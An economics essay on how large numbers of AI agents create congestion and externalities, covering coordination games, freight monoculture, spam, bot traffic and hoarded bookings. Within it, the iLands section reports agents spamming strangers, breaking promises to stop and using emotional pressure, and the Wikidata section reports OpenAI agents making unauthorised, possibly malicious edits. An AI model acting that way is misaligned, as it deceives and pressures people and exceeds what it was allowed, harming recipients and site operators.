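Johnson's explanation uses the same arithmetic as the variance formula. When agents could sense one another's tendencies, they usually sorted into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. If each group moves as a block, the variance is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together. A block of three overloads a resource with room for two but not one with room for four. At a capacity of two, the overload rate was 11.9 percentage points lower with sensing than for the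 same agents without it.

These models are far weaker than the agents now on sale, and they never reason about the game or read its rules. Johnson replies that phones, cars and medical devices will run small models when they can't rely on an internet connection. That is fair for such devices, but we learn little from it about a crowd of shopping or emailing agents that run on large commercial models.

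The companion study by Mori and Johnson does use large models. Four agents each decide whether to use a resource that they know has room for two. An agent gains a point if it goes and there is room, or if it stays away and the resource is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point. The larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models from the same companies. Agents choosing by coin flip would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

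Coin flips are a demanding standard for self-interested agents. If the other three flip coins, an agent wins half the time by going and only one time in eight by staying away, so it should go. In the equilibrium where all four go with the same probability, each goes about 65 percent of the time and they overload the resource in about 57 percent of rounds. Compared with that equilibrium, the smaller models did about as well as independent selfish players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

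Even that gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. The runs also differed in the personalities the researchers assigned to the agents, which can matter more than size. With three large-model agents and room for one, the overload rate ranged from 25 percent when all were told to be cautious to 89 percent when all were told to be optimistic. Mori and Johnson also report that in a set of four-agent runs with large models, 19 of 20 agents belonged to a group that took part in overloads in only 21 percent of rounds on average. These can't be the same runs that produced the 72.5 percent figure, because every overload there involves at least three of the four agents.

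Results differ for newer models in smaller games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each played two-player games against copies of themselves and did better than the Nash equilibrium in nearly all of them. Several open models struggled most with games that reward players for making different choices. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test the two leading models in larger groups, where correlated choices would matter more.

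### A freight market with one favourite

Agents that choose a supplier can also end up choosing the same one. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave people worse off even when the algorithm is better than what each decision-maker would otherwise use, because everyone then makes the same mistakes.

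*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which 50 language-model agents each hire one of 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each agent names three firms in order of preference, and the first with enough room takes the load. Together the firms have 30 percent more capacity than an average day requires, but each can serve only a fraction of the agents.

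On the first day, before any agent had learned anything from the market, the favourite firm received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. When given the same set of firms, the populations of agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all had the same favourite. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable established firms, and a sensible choice for any one customer.

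The market then corrected part of the problem. The favourite turned customers away and raised its price, so agents tried other firms, including new ones with no ratings. The three most popular firms' share of first choices fell from 79 percent on day one to about 46 percent by the end of the month, compared with 18 percent if agents chose at random. Meanwhile, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units.

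Much of that increase is a pecuniary externality, because the trucking firms gained what the shippers lost. But the loads that no firm carried were a real loss. When the platform showed each firm's remaining capacity for the day, failed loads almost disappeared, the top three firms' share fell to 29 percent, and the combined gain of shippers and firms rose by about a fifth.

All 50 agents used the same prompt apart from a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. The researchers therefore treat the first-day pile-up as a worst case. Companies that build their own agents would probably make the same choice less often.

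### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Independently built systems can still end up alike, as some hedge funds discovered in August 2007. These "quant" funds used statistical models to buy hundreds of stocks and bet against hundreds of others, which was supposed to protect them from movements in the overall market. Many traded on a large scale with borrowed money, unlike mildly profit-seeking agents, but they had the same kind of crowding problem.

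The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. In 2006, its daily returns typically varied by about half a percentage point. On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007 it lost 1.16, 2.83 and 2.86 percent, although other markets were calm on the first two of those days. On 10 August it gained 5.92 percent. Some real funds reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month to date.

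Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. That pushed down the prices of stocks similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had bet against. As their losses grew, other funds reduced their positions, which deepened the losses and caused them to miss part of the rebound. Each fund was well diversified, but their portfolios overlapped. Competition had made the problem worse by reducing returns. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, so funds had to borrow more to deliver the returns investors expected.

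The two called this explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. Their later work with transaction data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), supports the idea of a hurried sale but finds that it began earlier, with a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from 8 August, which would have made prices move more.

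### Whether a mix of models helps

Johnson's study gives a good reason to value independent choices but little reason to prefer a single model, even though it seems to show that diverse models make things worse when a resource is scarce. The population that did best under scarcity was described as identical models, but its agents chose independently at random, with probability C/N. Setting that probability requires someone to know both numbers. Among the populations that learned, identical models overloaded a scarce resource more often than diverse ones.

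In the freight market, splitting the agents among three companies' models reduced the top three firms' share only from 46 to 41 percent, and with five runs that drop could be chance. We would expect a small drop if all three models prefer the same firm. The quant funds also had different owners and different software, but they held many of the same stocks.

Differences in behaviour can help even when every agent runs on the same model. In the road game, agents that saw only travel times flocked to the emptier road, while warned agents avoided it. When 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the other 15 saw travel times, the average journey took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everyone was.

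Dividing agents among several models would only partly reduce the swings, even if the models' habits were independent. If n agents divide equally among k models, and all users of a given model make the same choice, the variance is proportional to n²/k instead of n². Three models would therefore cut the typical swing by about 42 percent, compared with 99 percent if each of 10,000 agents made its own random choice.

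Mori and Johnson therefore suggest having a language model set the odds and then making each decision by random draw. They found that the randomness in a model's text generation is a poor substitute, because differently worded answers can still contain the same choice. In the two-road example, such a rule could last without enforcement, since no commuter gains by abandoning the random draw while the others keep using it. The rule is less stable when there isn't room for everyone, because an agent that expects the others to hold back half the time does better by always going.

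## Flooded inboxes and the loss of effort as a signal

Unlike a road, which slows down when too many agents use it, an email system will accept almost any number of messages, but people have limited time to read them. Once more messages arrive than a person will open, each new one lowers the chance that the others get read. Senders can make up for that by sending more, because another message takes almost no money or effort.

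### How cheap messages crowd one another out

*Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models readers who decide how many unsolicited messages to examine based on how useful such messages are on average. The amount of mail, however, depends on the profit of the marginal sender, for whom sending is only just worthwhile.

Suppose a reader receives n messages, can't tell them apart before opening them, and opens 20. Each message then has a 20/n chance of being opened. If an opened message earns its sender v, sending is profitable as long as 20v/n is more than the cost of sending a message. Now suppose 50 firms have offers that suit this reader and earn 20 cents per opened message, while any number of other senders have unsuitable offers that earn 5 cents per opened message.

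| Cost of sending a message | Messages sent | Chance that the reader opens a given message | Suitable offers among the 20 opened | Profit per message for a firm with a suitable offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 cents | 50 | 40% | 20 | 5.5 cents |
| 1 cent | 100 | 20% | 10 | 3 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 0.3 cents |

When a message costs 2.5 cents, senders with unsuitable offers don't send any, because even a 40 percent chance of earning 5 cents is worth only 2 cents. When it costs 0.1 cents, they keep joining until there are 950 of them. The 50 firms with suitable offers then pay less per message, but they would earn far more if the price were still 2.5 cents.

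The reader can't fix this by making more time. If the reader opens 40 messages a day instead of 20, the number sent doubles to 2,000, and the 40 still include only one suitable offer. The reader is more likely to open fewer, since the average message has become less useful. Anderson and de Palma conclude that a higher cost of sending can lead people to examine more messages, because the average message improves. They don't conclude that less mail is always better, and a market can also produce too few messages or the wrong ones.

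*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* gives a reason to make senders do more of the sorting. They know what a message contains, while the reader has to open it to find out.

The pressure to send more is strongest for an agent that has to earn a fixed amount. If it needs one opened message a day, it must send 5 when 20 percent of messages are opened, but 50 when 2 percent are. The extra messages then lower the open rate further for every sender.

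### What spam cost and how filters contained it

Spam can be worth sending even when each message earns very little. For their 2008 paper *Spamalytics*, Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in its pharmacy advertisements to lead to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases of about $100 each. That is one attempted purchase per 12 million messages, which would have brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per message.

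Even if only one message in a hundred took up a second of somebody's time, readers would have lost about $17,000 worth of time so that the pharmacy could take in $2,700. This values time at half a cent a second, the same rate used for the thousand shops.

*The Economics of Spam* (Justin Rao and David Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs to other people for every dollar of revenue. Rao and Reiley put the equivalent figure for driving a car at about 10 cents. In the example of the thousand shops it is $1.25, much closer to the figure for driving than to the one for spam.

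Mail providers contained spam mainly by filtering it, not by making it expensive to send. They refused mail from computers known to send spam, and about three quarters of Storm's pharmacy messages never got past the receiving mail servers. They also learned from complaints, because a bulk message goes to millions of people in much the same form, and once the first few mark it as junk, providers can filter it for the rest. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) credits Google and other providers with largely solving the problem.

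This protection is weaker when every recipient gets a different message from a legitimate account. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* describes a case in which agents sent well-intentioned emails to strangers through properly authenticated systems. Authentication can confirm where a message came from but not whether anyone wanted it, and these emails still triggered the signals that providers associate with abuse.

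### The iLands agents

In late July 2026, a company called PawLogic launched iLands, a platform on which people create AI agents that look for work and pay their own running costs. *iLands launches* (PawLogic, 2026) explains that an agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens, the platform's currency for computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, according to a statement by the company's founder, Kaixin Tang, that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared on 10 September. Tang also said that 1,000 tokens represent about a dollar of computing, which means an average agent costs about 23 cents a day. Its starting balance lasts between two and six weeks, and a single $20 job would keep it running for almost three months.

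Many agents looked for that job by emailing strangers. They offered to check an article for $20, point out small errors in old maps, or explain what an AI agent is. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith counted more than a dozen such emails in three days. The senders typically asked for about $25. Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that about 40 had arrived in a week.

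Producing 40 emails takes very little activity per agent. Tang put the population at more than 27,000 agents, and Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, reports that the site showed over 70,000 active agents by 16 September. At the latter figure, if each email came from a different agent, only one agent in 1,750 had to choose Sebo that week. Nearly all the emails mentioned Sebo's research on AI minds, which suggests that the agents' choices were correlated. Agents searching for someone who might take an AI's request seriously will tend to find the same few people.

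Some of the agents were careful. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows the public log of an agent called Valdris, which was selling a short game adventure for 2,500 tokens, or $2.50. On 12 September, Valdris read a gaming site's guidelines, found that the site did not accept AI-generated work, and sent no email. But Antipov reports that other agents repeated their offers after promising not to, and that one tried 19 times to register on a Mastodon server. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent whose profile picture looked like a child and whose email called finding work "a survival mechanic". Such emotional pressure is hard to count as an ordinary way of seeking profit.

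Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may well be true. PawLogic had given tens of thousands of agents a running cost, a way to send email and the freedom to find customers, so it isn't surprising that they would email strangers without being told to.

Accounts differ on who was supposed to profit. Smith says the agents were working to pay for their own tokens, not to enrich their creators, which fits PawLogic's description of payment staying with the agent. Koebler says the people running the agents could in theory make money from them. Codega thinks a user probably told Valdris to create and market its adventure. PawLogic may also benefit, since Tang said the company was covering much of the agents' computing cost, and an agent that buys its own tokens presumably reduces that bill. It is therefore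 unclear who the principal is, or whether there is more than one. There may also have been little profit to divide, since the agent in Tangermann's article had received no orders in 26 days.

By mid-September the emails carried an unsubscribe link that let recipients block either that email's sender or all iLands mail. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write, rules for stopping contact, and a check to keep several agents from approaching the same person. The check matters most in a case like Sebo's, because even a limit of one email per agent would let 40 agents send one person 40 emails. In Anderson and de Palma's model, letting people opt out is better than banning unsolicited messages, but too many people opt out because they have no reason to consider what senders lose.

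The platform was still running a month later. On 12 October, an iLands agent posted *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026). The agent confirmed that the emails were real, noted that Smith's article gave several different counts, and invited readers to send it claims to check. It said that, unlike the agents in the story, it wrote "where people came looking". One post by an interested party doesn't show whether the emails had become less common overall.

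iLands was also an unusually easy flood to stop. Smith's emails all came from one domain, so a single filter rule could block them, and one company could change the limits for every agent. Such measures do less against thousands of owners who each run an agent from an ordinary account. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, wrote in late November of receiving many AI-written sales emails every day, without unsubscribe links because they didn't come from a mailing list.

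### When a tailored letter no longer shows effort

Such emails take up readers' time and also remove one way of deciding which emails to read. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes an iLands pitch that correctly named the competitors of JayJay's database product and offered a $20 research report. JayJay couldn't fault the targeting. A few years ago, an email like that would have shown that somebody had spent several minutes on it, and a busy recipient might have read it for that reason alone.

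The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can carry information. Suppose a letter that convinces an employer is worth $10 to a job applicant. A good programmer, who understands the job quickly, can write one in $5 worth of time, while a weak programmer would need $20 worth. Only the good programmer will bother, so the employer can tell from the letter that the applicant is good, even if the job involves no letter writing. This depends on the difference between their costs. If a language model can write an equally good letter for either of them for 10 cents, most of that difference disappears, both applicants send a letter, and the employer learns nothing from it.

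Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, and split the sample at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model graded how well each proposal was tailored to its job, judging, for example, whether the applicant understood the goal of the task. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals received no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

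Before ChatGPT, employers on a freelance job website favored proposals tailored to their job posts. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Employers had reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals reflected more effort and predicted successful completion of the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, higher tailoring scores were associated with less effort.

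To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed written proposals from it. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, partly because workers who could no longer show their ability had to compete on price. Employers ended up very slightly better off because lower wages made up for weaker hires. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent. These figures come from a simulation, not from hiring after 2022, when AI changed other things as well.

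In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened after the same website introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who lacked access. They had data on 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. Access to the tool made cover letters more tailored. But across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, and it fell further among employers who had recently hired.

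That correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had involved real work, so applicants who wrote their own lost some of the benefit of doing so. Like the readers' lost time, this is an externality, but it harms other senders.

Employers turned to applicants' records instead, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This is consistent with the simulation, since a 1 percent loss would be hard to detect and the study followed the market for only about five months after the launch.

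### Applications, bug reports and papers

People also sent more applications because writing them took less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but employers filled about the same share of jobs. Each application therefore had less than half its former chance of success. Proposals also became longer, so an employer who went through every one would have read about 6,900 words per job, up from 2,600.

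Workers as a group may not have saved any time. The average application took 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT and 1.08 minutes in the later data, but the total time applicants spent on each job rose from about 43 minutes to 68 because each job drew more applications. The timings are rough and leave out many applications, but a contest for a fixed prize would produce this pattern. AI may not explain the whole increase in applications, as the share from people with no previous jobs on the site also rose. Cui and colleagues cite a similar trend at LinkedIn, which reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45 percent in a year.

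In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects 50 kinds of communication in which the effort of writing once limited how much people sent, from grant proposals and patent applications to letters to politicians. The evidence is uneven, and Narayanan marks much of it as coming from companies with something to sell. Researchers found that AI wrote 51 percent of spam by April 2025, but that doesn't show that people received more spam. One cybersecurity company cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, so an employee could draft 20 emails in the time one used to take.

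The catalogue also uses an older version of the study by Cui and colleagues, in which AI raised applicants' chances of a reply by 51 percent. In the version revised in November 2026, access to the tool raised those chances by 5.2 percent, and that estimate is not robust. The main finding, that the link between tailoring and replies weakened by about half, is almost unchanged.

When a bug report takes little effort to write and might earn a reward, developers can receive many that describe no real flaw. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that fewer than 5 percent of the reports received in 2025 had described a real flaw, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years. The developers had to check at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about 7.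 They stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

Plausible detail accounts for much of the time wasted on ordinary bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher on AI-written reports about the coding tool Pi, which contained guesses about causes and comparisons with the wrong parts of the code. Ronacher wants the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error instead. Good reports used to be long because the writer had investigated the problem, but a short report may now be more useful. Most of this evidence is testimony from maintainers, and it could soon be out of date. Better models should make fewer false reports, but someone will still have to check the true ones.

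The data are better for academic papers. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before formal review. Researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted about a third more papers on one preprint server and over 50% more on two others. Papers with more complex writing had previously been more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among papers apparently written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Polished prose would now mislead editors who used it as a quick guide to quality. The software the study used to detect AI writing makes mistakes, and researchers who adopted AI may have been about to write more anyway.

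A flood can also be repetitive. Neil Clarke, who edits a science fiction magazine, received machine-written fiction early on. In *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*, Clarke describes receiving dozens of versions of one story, in which three scientists save the Earth in the year "2250-something". The submitters probably had no contact with one another, but they were using similar tools. Repetition does make such a flood easier to recognise.

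### Whether AI filters would restore the balance

Filters beat bulk spam, so perhaps AI filters will do the same for AI-written messages. JayJay imagines an inbox agent that checks each sender, compares the offer with what its owner needs, and passes on only what deserves attention. This is a strong reply to the concern about lost time. The thousand shops took up $25 worth of each reader's time a day, but if a filter could examine a message for 0.1 cents, checking all thousand would cost the reader $1 a day.

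The filter's effect depends on whether it can tell good offers from bad ones. If it only summarises messages to help its owner get through more of them, it attracts more mail, like the reader who opened 40 instead of 20. If it rejects unsuitable offers, those offers stop earning money and their senders have a reason to give up. But senders will adapt. Heer quotes the software developer Paul Kafasis, who wrote in November 2026 that well-written, targeted messages were overwhelming their spam filters. JayJay expects an arms race in which one machine sends pitches and another rejects them, while people pay for both.

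Even a perfect filter may block too much. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, point out that filters stop messages that benefit the sender more than they harm the recipient. If a message costs its reader 2 cents of time and would earn its sender 10 cents, blocking it saves the reader 2 cents but forgoes a net gain of 8 cents. A payment from sender to reader could leave both better off, which is part of the case for postage and deposits.

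Filters do much less to restore the lost signal. An AI can read 63 proposals in seconds, but if tailoring no longer predicts who will finish the job, reading the letters more carefully won't show who will. The employer needs other evidence, such as a short paid trial or the applicant's record. The record may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in their ability.

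### People who could not write such messages before

Effort was always an unfair test for some people. An excellent programmer with weak English might need an hour to write a letter that a mediocre programmer with fluent English could finish in five minutes. Cui and colleagues found that the workers whose earlier letters were least tailored improved the most when they got the AI tool. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output, between 43 and 89 percent, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write in English as a second language.

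When the number of jobs stays the same, raising one applicant's chance of being hired lowers another's. That can still be an improvement if the old system was turning away the better worker. Galdin and Silbert's simulation suggests that the change instead favored weaker workers on average, but it infers ability partly from the effort workers put into their proposals. A skilled programmer who found writing hard could therefore look less able in the data than they were. Tailored proposals did once predict successful work, which is evidence that they measured more than skill in English, but this doesn't show how many good workers were excluded.

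The benefit is clearer where people aren't competing for the same place. Narayanan's list includes insurance claims, customer complaints and challenges to tax bills. The effort these required kept their numbers down, but it also kept some people from getting money they were owed. If an AI-written letter gets someone a valid refund, the company has another letter to answer and less money, but only the extra work is a loss to society as a whole.

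People who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 13 percent of its applications before ChatGPT's release and 21 percent afterwards. Many newcomers to a labour market can now produce a convincing letter, but they may gain less from it because employers have begun to look instead at past work, which newcomers don't have.

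## Overloaded websites and booked-out slots

A program can use up other people's resources without sending anyone a message. To read a web page, it sends a request of a few hundred characters to the site's server, which finds or builds the page and sends it back. A shopping agent might read 50 pages to save its owner a few dollars. The owner pays almost nothing for the requests, while the sites pay for the computers and connections that answer them.

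### Why a bot's request costs more than a reader's

Large sites keep copies of popular pages in a cache so they don't have to rebuild them for every reader. A site with a million pages might cache the 10,000 most popular. Sending a cached copy might cost it 0.001 cents, and building a page 0.02 cents. If 95 percent of people's requests are for cached pages, the average request from a person costs about 0.002 cents. A crawler is a program that works through a site page by page. Only 1 percent of the pages it requests are in the cache, so its average request costs about 0.02 cents, ten times as much.

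One complete pass by the crawler costs the site $198. If a hundred companies each make a pass every month, the site pays $19,800 a month, although one shared copy would have given them all the same text. Each company's own pass costs it almost nothing, so none has much reason to organise the sharing.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes this pattern at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. People tend to read the same few articles, while crawlers read in bulk and visit unpopular pages, which more often must come from the Foundation's main data centres. This traffic costs more to serve, and bots produced at least 65 percent of it while making about 35 percent of page views. A bot's page view therefore produced roughly 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person's. The engineers noticed the bots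 because most of the costlier traffic didn't run a page's code as a browser normally would. An agent that operates a real browser could pass that test, so the bots' true share may be higher.

Bots may also increase the work a server does to answer people's requests. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment with Varnish, a program that caches web pages. The share of requests that missed the cache doubled when AI traffic reached 25 percent of the total, and tripled when it reached 100 percent. If AI requests always missed three times as often as human requests, and didn't affect how often human requests missed, then 25 percent AI traffic should have raised misses by only half. One explanation is that the unusual pages bots requested pushed popular ones out of the cache. Another is that AI requests miss less often when there are more of them, because they begin to repeat one another.

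Some requests are useless even to the sender. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory describes bots that get caught in endless loops and request thousands of dead links. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, found that several teams at one large company may fetch the same data, because the company doesn't always know what its own crawlers are doing. AI assistants can also repeat requests by fetching a page when a user asks about it. If a thousand people ask about the same news story, the publisher may receive anywhere from one request to a thousand, depending on how long the assistant keeps its copy of the page and whether it shares that copy between users.

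Human visits help pay for a site because some readers see advertisements, subscribe or donate. A crawler does none of these, though it may send readers later. The network company Cloudflare measures this exchange by counting how many pages a platform's crawlers request for each visit the platform sends back. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, the figure for Anthropic was about 4,600 in late June 2026 and below 2,000 in July. The drop came as Anthropic split its traffic among separate crawlers for different purposes, so it is weak evidence that publishers were getting a better deal.

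### How much of the web's traffic is automated

Estimates of bot traffic vary widely because the companies that publish them count different things. *terms.txt* reports a figure from the security company Imperva. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports one from Cloudflare's chief executive, and Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) reports one from 51Degrees, which identifies the devices visiting a website.

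| Company | What it counted | Share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imperva, 2025 | All automated requests to its customers, including those between programs | Above 53% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | All automated requests for web content | 57.5% |
| 51Degrees, September 2026 | AI bots only | 13% |

Imperva and Cloudflare sell protection against bots, and 51Degrees also has a commercial interest in the subject. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but they shouldn't be read as a measure of AI agents. Imperva's and Cloudflare's numbers include search engines, monitoring tools and simple scripts, and neither company separates out agents. A share of requests is also a poor guide to a share of costs, as Wikimedia's figures show.

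The growth of agent traffic is clearer than its size. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI buyers, cites network data in which crawling triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, from a low base. This traffic is a better example of many modest agents than the collection of training data, because a few large companies do much of that collection.

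Surveys show that the trouble extends beyond Wikipedia. In April 2025, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which run free online collections of research. Knowledgespeak reports that more than 90 percent of the 66 that replied encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* covers 43 respondents from museums, libraries and archives. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots collecting training data. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may not hold for others. Few of the 43 had tracked bots before a crisis, and many noticed the growth only when it knocked a collection offline, so their view of the cause is also less certain.

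Small sites have little spare capacity. At the Pratt Institute, Matt Miller found that disguised bots were sending nearly a million requests a day, or about 12 every second, to a research lab's database. In a March 2025 post titled "Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face", Drew DeVault, who founded the software-hosting site SourceHut, reported spending between 20 and 100 percent of working time in any given week fending off crawlers.

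Even a large site can lose the spare capacity it keeps for busy days. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and video grew by 50 percent, mostly because of automated downloads. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate. Total network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and some pages loaded slowly for about an hour. A connection that can carry 100 units can absorb a surge of 40 if its normal load is 50, but not if its normal load has risen to 75.

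The Foundation was partly responsible for how people fetched its images. A Wikipedia editor replying to Mueller and colleagues pointed out that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of the images for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to take it piece by piece. Mueller agreed that a bulk copy could help researchers but doubted that it would satisfy companies, which prefer one tool that works on every site. Crawlers were also taking material that Wikimedia did offer in bulk.

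### The Wikidata outage

Wikidata is a free database of facts that anyone can search through its query service. On 7 May 2026, scrapers, which are programs that extract data from websites, began sending the service more queries than it could handle. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) relays the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that half of outside queries timed out and six servers held data more than 20 hours old.

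The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), records that the overloaded database began refusing requests, including those from the program that kept its data up to date. As the data grew stale, a separate safeguard slowed requests to Wikidata itself so that the query service could catch up. This could affect people who had never used the query service.

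On Friday 8 May, the engineers limited the heaviest users they could find, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had worked from a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed one scraper. In such a sample, a query that occupies a database for many seconds counts the same as a quick page view. On Monday they found the scraper in the service's own logs and restricted it, and timeouts returned to normal.

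In October, Wikimedia said that agents run by OpenAI had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, and that this activity was possibly tied to the outage. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the agents made unauthorised edits, some of them potentially malicious. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. If its agents were the main cause, this was one operator's failure, more like the Knight Capital case than that of the thousand shops. The same queries from thousands of small users would have caused the same chain of failures, but restricting one scraper would not have ended it.

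### Tables, driving tests and tickets

A restaurant can't add tables for one evening the way a website can add servers. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday in San Francisco in 2027 when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get a table, even though there are empty tables in fully booked restaurants.

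Suppose a town has 900 restaurant tables and 700 parties who want to eat out. If each party books one table, everyone eats and 200 tables stay empty. If every assistant tries to hold three tables so that its user can choose later, the first 300 parties take all 900 and the other 400 find nothing. The 300 then cancel 600 tables. If they cancel by noon, the remaining parties can still book, but if they cancel at eight in the evening, most of those tables stay empty. Holding a spare table is free, and the more other people hoard, the more sense it makes to book early and hold several.

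That scenario is fictional, and most documented cases involve people who hoard slots to resell them. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in December 2025 that learner drivers were waiting an average of 22 weeks for a practical test, up from about five before the pandemic. Resellers were charging up to £500 for a test that officially costs £62 on weekdays. They could book a slot under one learner's details and later replace them with a buyer's.

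That shortage came mainly from tests cancelled during the pandemic and too few examiners to catch up, not from resale. The extra £438 is largely a transfer from the learner to the reseller, and the waste comes from how people compete for slots. Resellers run software that checks for cancellations all day, and learners pay for rival software that does the same, but neither adds any tests. Some learners also book before they are ready because they expect a long wait. In November 2025, the government announced that it would let only learners book and manage their own tests.

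Concert tickets are also worth rushing to buy, because they often sell for less than some fans would pay. New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that a single bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert within one minute, despite a supposed limit of four per customer. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused one ticket broker of using thousands of accounts to buy 379,776 tickets in about 14 months. Buyers on that scale are not mild profit-seekers, but a thousand people whose assistants each bought four tickets to resell would leave other fans in much the same position without exceeding the limit.

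### Failed trades on blockchains

The closest match to many programs seeking tiny profits is on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions kept by many computers. New transactions go into blocks, each with room for a limited amount of computing work. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are networks built on the Ethereum blockchain to make transactions cheaper.

Arbitrage bots look for tokens they can buy on one exchange and sell for more on another. Because prices may change before a transaction runs, many bots send transactions that check prices on arrival and trade only if there is still a gap. Most of these transactions make no trade but still use space in the block.

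If an attempt costs 0.1 cents and the gap is worth 12 cents, bots as a group can make up to 120 attempts before they lose money. Cutting the fee to 0.01 cents raises that to 1,200. Lower fees therefore attract more failed transactions, much as cheap email attracted more unsuitable offers. Adding capacity may not help for long if it lowers fees again.

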